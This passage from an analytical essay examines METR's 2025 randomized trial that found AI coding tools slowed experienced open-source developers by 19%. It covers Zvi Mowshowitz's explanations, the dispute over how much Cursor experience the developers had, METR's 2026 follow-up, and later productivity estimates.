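METR left ten more factors open, some of which would change what the slowdown means. Developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they had AI, so they may have been doing more within each task. However, the difference wasn't statistically significant, and writing more lines doesn't necessarily mean achieving more. Some developers found working with AI less effortful, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial, so they may have taken longer partly because they were working less hard. Others said that being in an experiment had led them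 to overuse AI. Heavy AI users may also have declined to take part because they didn't want to give it up for half their tasks, a problem that became severe in METR's follow-up. METR also couldn't determine whether more skilled use, or letting the models do far more computation per request, would have turned the slowdown into a speedup.

### How far does the result apply?

Becker and colleagues listed in a table what the trial does not show. The trial is not evidence that AI fails to speed up most developers, or people in other fields. It also doesn't rule out better ways of using the same tools, or gains for people with much more practice. They wrote that the result was consistent with large speedups on small new projects and in unfamiliar code, and they expected that more reliable or faster AI could speed up these same developers. The developers did most of the tasks in February and March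 2025, so the AI tools they used were a few months behind the frontier when METR published the trial in July. Becker told McKenzie that the setting was "extremely weird" and that it was interesting for the same reasons.

A later reanalysis on LessWrong, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, tried to estimate what other trials of the same AI tools might have found. For METR's own developers and tasks, it lowered the estimated slowdown by only one or two percentage points. But it put the probability that the average effect across many such trials would be a slowdown at just 66% to 79%. One trial can't show how much results vary between trials, so most of these figures assume the variation found in collections of medical and economic experiments, and the lowest uses a deliberately vague assumption. Results for AI coding tools may vary more or less than that. Still, allowing for some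 variation is more realistic than allowing for none, and it makes the 19% slowdown a poor guide to what a different group of developers would have experienced, even in early 2025.

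## How did Mowshowitz explain the slowdown, and what has later evidence shown?

Mowshowitz discussed the randomized controlled trial (RCT) in a July 2025 post, *On METR's AI Coding RCT*. He accepted the slowdown as real, but thought it came from an unusually bad setting for AI and from developers who were mostly new to the tools. The first explanation has held up well. Nobody has properly tested the second, because by the time METR repeated the experiment, both the tools and people's skill at using them had improved.

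### His explanation in July 2025

Mowshowitz praised METR for running the experiment and for publishing a result that went against its interest and that AI sceptics were likely to quote misleadingly. The result surprised people at METR. David Rein, one of the trial's authors, had doubted it was worth running because a speedup seemed obvious to him. Kokotajlo, who had used METR's time-horizon chart to argue for AGI in 2028, said the trial had lengthened his timelines somewhat.

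Mowshowitz's first explanation was that a large open-source project is close to a worst case for AI when the developer already knows it deeply. Like METR, he pointed to local knowledge that the AI lacks, and also to the project's particular conventions. He thought AI helps most when the work is unfamiliar or when people can adapt the task to the tool. Developers in the trial had fixed their tasks in advance, which he called great experimental design, but this left them little room to adapt.

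Mowshowitz also made several smaller points. Code that would be good enough elsewhere fell short of these projects' standards, and developers accepted only 39% of what Cursor generated. Because they were paid by the hour, they were tempted to let the AI run and to work inefficiently. They weren't running several agents at once, and better models than Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were already available by July.

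Some of these points are weaker than others. Mowshowitz wrote that METR had identified the projects' standards as the biggest factor, but in a thread he quotes, METR said it had found no single reason for the slowdown. Hourly pay applied to both kinds of task, so it could only have caused a slowdown if AI made it easier to slack off. That's possible, since people may check social media while waiting for a model. Ruben Bloom, a participant who admits to that habit, said he had been more conscientious during the trial and had too much to do to drag out the work.

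Mowshowitz didn't think these circumstances were "enough to explain the result", so his verdict depends largely on whether the developers knew how to use the tools.

### Had the developers learned to use Cursor?

Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, called METR's analysis wildly misleading. By his count, only one of the 16 developers had more than a week's experience with Cursor. That developer was 20% faster with AI. Shear accused METR of making the others' experience look varied by dividing "less than a week" into four bands, from under an hour to 50 hours. He concluded that people are less productive while they learn these tools, and that the trial showed almost nothing about experienced users.

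Rein replied with figures for the developers' experience with language models in general. Seven had used them for hundreds of hours, seven for between 10 and 100 hours, and two for fewer than 10. He thought "moderate AI experience" was a fair description. The two were counting different kinds of experience, and their real disagreement was about how much practice with a chatbot like ChatGPT carries over to Cursor. Shear expected very little, and METR expected much more.

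Mowshowitz agreed with Shear that these are different skills. But Becker and colleagues had found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of Cursor use, and he thought developers should have been getting faster if there was so much to learn. He wrote that he could see it going either way.

In the comments on Mowshowitz's post, a reader pointed out that "steep learning curve" has two meanings. Mowshowitz meant that people improve quickly, while Shear seemed to mean that improvement is hard. If Shear is right, 50 hours without progress is unsurprising. That would also count against the view that AI was already speeding up most programmers, because Cursor had only made its agent mode the default in February 2025, and many of its users that summer were presumably still in the slow phase.

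The one experienced developer Shear cited is also weak evidence. Estimates for single developers are very rough, and the estimate for Bloom ranged from a 40% speedup to a 200% slowdown. People who benefit from a tool are also more likely to keep using it, so the speedup may have led to the experience.

Another commenter, who had advised METR on the trial's statistics, doubted that the developers were unusually unskilled with Cursor. Fourteen of the 16 rated themselves average or better at using it by the end, and METR staff who worked on the project thought their use looked reasonable. METR had also told the expert forecasters that only 25% of the developers had used Cursor before (the true figure was 44%), and the experts still predicted a large speedup. The self-ratings are weak evidence, because the same developers badly misjudged AI's effect on their speed. The forecasts are better evidence,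 but they only show that the experts didn't expect Cursor to be hard to learn, and the experts were wrong about the result. The commenter conceded that enough practice should eventually end the slowdown.

### Two participants, two explanations

Quentin Anthony had the best result of the 16, a 38% speedup. If Shear's 20% is also right, the developer who gained the most was not the one with the most Cursor experience. Anthony mostly blamed bad habits for the others' results. He thought some developers kept asking the AI to solve the whole problem in one go because that is more enjoyable than working through it, and some got distracted while they waited. He also thought the models did some kinds of work poorly.

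Domenic Denicola had a worse experience with the tools and blamed them more than his own inexperience. He is the only active maintainer of jsdom, a project of about a million lines that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. He did 19 tasks for the trial, nine of them with AI allowed. One of those, a performance problem he had expected to take 30 minutes, took more than four hours. Cursor's agent repeatedly failed to follow the project's style, even with examples in neighbouring folders. When he asked models to implement web standards, they tended to write from memory instead of following the text, and one kept adding a constant that the standard doesn't contain.

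Denicola had little experience with coding agents before the trial, but doubted that this mattered much, because he found agent mode easy to learn. His account mostly supports Mowshowitz's first explanation, while Anthony's fits the second better. Denicola's account also suggests why practice didn't help more. He never wrote standing instructions for the AI about jsdom's conventions, because he judged that nine tasks were too few to justify the effort. One of Mowshowitz's readers had likewise argued that learning to use these tools includes preparing the project for them, and that developers timing each task have little reason to do so.

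### Why both METR results can be true

Mowshowitz quotes an observation by Wildeford that explains more than either side of the Cursor dispute.

Wildeford cited METR's earlier finding that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Time horizons are based on how long a task takes a newcomer, but the people in the trial worked at a maintainer's pace. A fix that takes a newcomer an hour might take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes, and writing a prompt, waiting for the model and checking its work can easily take that long. An AI can therefore match a competent newcomer on hour-long tasks and still slow down an expert.

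The same gap between maintainers and newcomers makes the trial's tasks look much harder for AI. Mowshowitz described them as modestly beyond what Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do alone. If a typical task's two-hour length is taken at face value, the model had about a one-in-three chance of completing it. But a task that takes a maintainer two hours could take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours, which lowers the model's chance to between 3% and 9%.

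These percentages are rough, since the ratio comes from a few issues in METR's own code. They may also be too pessimistic, because agents in METR's separate test often got the core of such tasks right. Wildeford suspected the trial would have gone differently with junior engineers, or with senior engineers on new projects. That fits the trial's finding that AI slowed developers less on work they knew less well.

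### His verdict, and what it rested on

Mowshowitz was "somewhat convinced" by Shear's explanation. He still called the trial a "meaningful update", because the result was so different from what people expected and the developers didn't seem to be improving with practice. But it didn't change his estimates of the normal case much, and he still considered AI "a vast productivity enhancer for most coders". He wanted a replication that covered other types of project and used people with much more direct experience, ideally at least a few weeks of full-time use. He thought such people should not be too hard to find.

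Mowshowitz also agreed that people's own reports of productivity gains from AI can't be trusted, yet the support for large gains in his post is mostly testimony. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, reported much larger gains for less fastidious coders. Eric Raymond, a veteran open-source developer, thought AI was far better at speeding up new projects than at improving large old ones. These are reasonable explanations of why the trial might not generalise, but they come from people judging their own work or their peers'.

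Unreliable reports can still contain some information. When using AI, the trial's developers took about 1.5 times as long as they believed. If everyone erred by that ratio, a programmer who thinks AI halves the time would save about a quarter of it. There is no good reason to expect the ratio to be constant, but programmers who report very large gains could still be saving time after a correction of this size.

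Becker and colleagues cite stronger evidence for a gain. One experiment found a 21% speedup on an artificial task, and in field studies AI raised measures of output by 14% to 51%. These studies make some benefit plausible for many programmers, but they don't support calling it "vast", even without adjusting for inflated output measures.

His later evidence was similar. In early 2026, *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5* relayed an estimate that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was writing 4% of public code changes on the hosting site GitHub, and Mowshowitz thought the real share was higher. He also described a personal exercise tracker that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built in an hour and said would have taken ten hours two years earlier. The GitHub estimate measures use rather than speed, and most of the trial's developers kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down.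 Karpathy's tracker was a small new project, where even METR expected AI to help.

### The February 2026 follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, including smaller and newer ones. By then, agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were in much wider use. METR (2026) reported these results in February:

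| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Neither follow-up result rules out zero effect, and neither does their average weighted by precision, a time saving of about 6%. The evidence that AI's effect on developers' speed had improved since early 2025 is stronger than the evidence for a saving. The returning developers' result differs from the original by about 2.3 standard errors on METR's logarithmic scale, if the two estimates are treated as independent. The returning and new developers' results differ by only about one standard error, which may be noise.

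METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers declined to take part for that reason, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made all this worse. Some similar selection affected the first trial, in which Bloom held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

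Other problems could have distorted the result in either direction. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken, and some produced work of different quality with and without AI. METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement. It based its belief that developers had become faster partly on conversations with them, a kind of evidence its first trial had called into question.

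This study was only partly the replication Mowshowitz had asked for. It covered a wider range of projects, and participants probably had more practice with AI. But the heaviest users, whom he most wanted tested, were the most likely to stay away. The study also couldn't show whether inexperience had caused the original slowdown, because the returning developers had better models as well as more practice. To separate the two effects, METR would need to give experienced users the models of early 2025.

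Mowshowitz covered the follow-up briefly in *AI #157*, in late February. He wrote that METR had clarified that the slowdown study was "now obsolete", and that the new experiment had run into trouble because the tools were too good and the pay too low. He reported the 18% speedup without its confidence interval, noted that new participants gained less, and added that the tools had improved again since. "Obsolete" fairly describes the 19% slowdown figure, which nobody should apply to 2026 tools, but it is too strong for the finding that developers misjudge their own speedup, which the follow-up did not overturn. His summary also gives the impression that METR had measured a clear speedup, when METR had said that its data were unreliable.

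### Other evidence from 2026

Mowshowitz's point about project standards has gained support. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. About half of the changes that passed the automated tests would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing. That adjustment matters because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had merged. The agents had no chance to respond to feedback, and the newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the result doesn't show a limit on what AI can do. METR said the result made the 2025 slowdown slightly less surprising.

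The benefit has become harder to measure, partly because AI changes what people choose to do. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) warns that a tenfold time saving on tasks done with AI probably doesn't mean ten times as much value. People use AI to make things they would otherwise have skipped, such as nice-to-have tools, and these are usually worth less.

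METR found the same difference in a survey it ran between February and April 2026. The 349 technical workers who responded gave median estimates that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between what developers believed and what METR measured. METR could check the public output of two of the seven people who gave the most extreme answers, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may well lean towards enthusiasts.

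Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the time-horizon paper, avoided self-reports by starting from Anthropic's figure that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In his simplest model, a researcher's total output grows by

$$U = M^{s}$$

where *M* is the growth in code and *s* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With *M* at 8 and *s* at one half, output rises 2.8-fold. If AI code is 1.83 times as long as human code for the same job, a rough figure Kwa drew from METR's first trial, the increase falls to about 2.1-fold. His central estimate was around 2.5, though others at METR disagreed.

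The model assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but the trial's developers kept using a tool that slowed them down. Kwa acknowledged this problem, but attributed the developers' misjudgement partly to inexperience with AI, which he said did not apply at Anthropic. Mowshowitz had found a similar explanation partly convincing a year earlier, though Kwa was giving his own opinion and had no new test of it.
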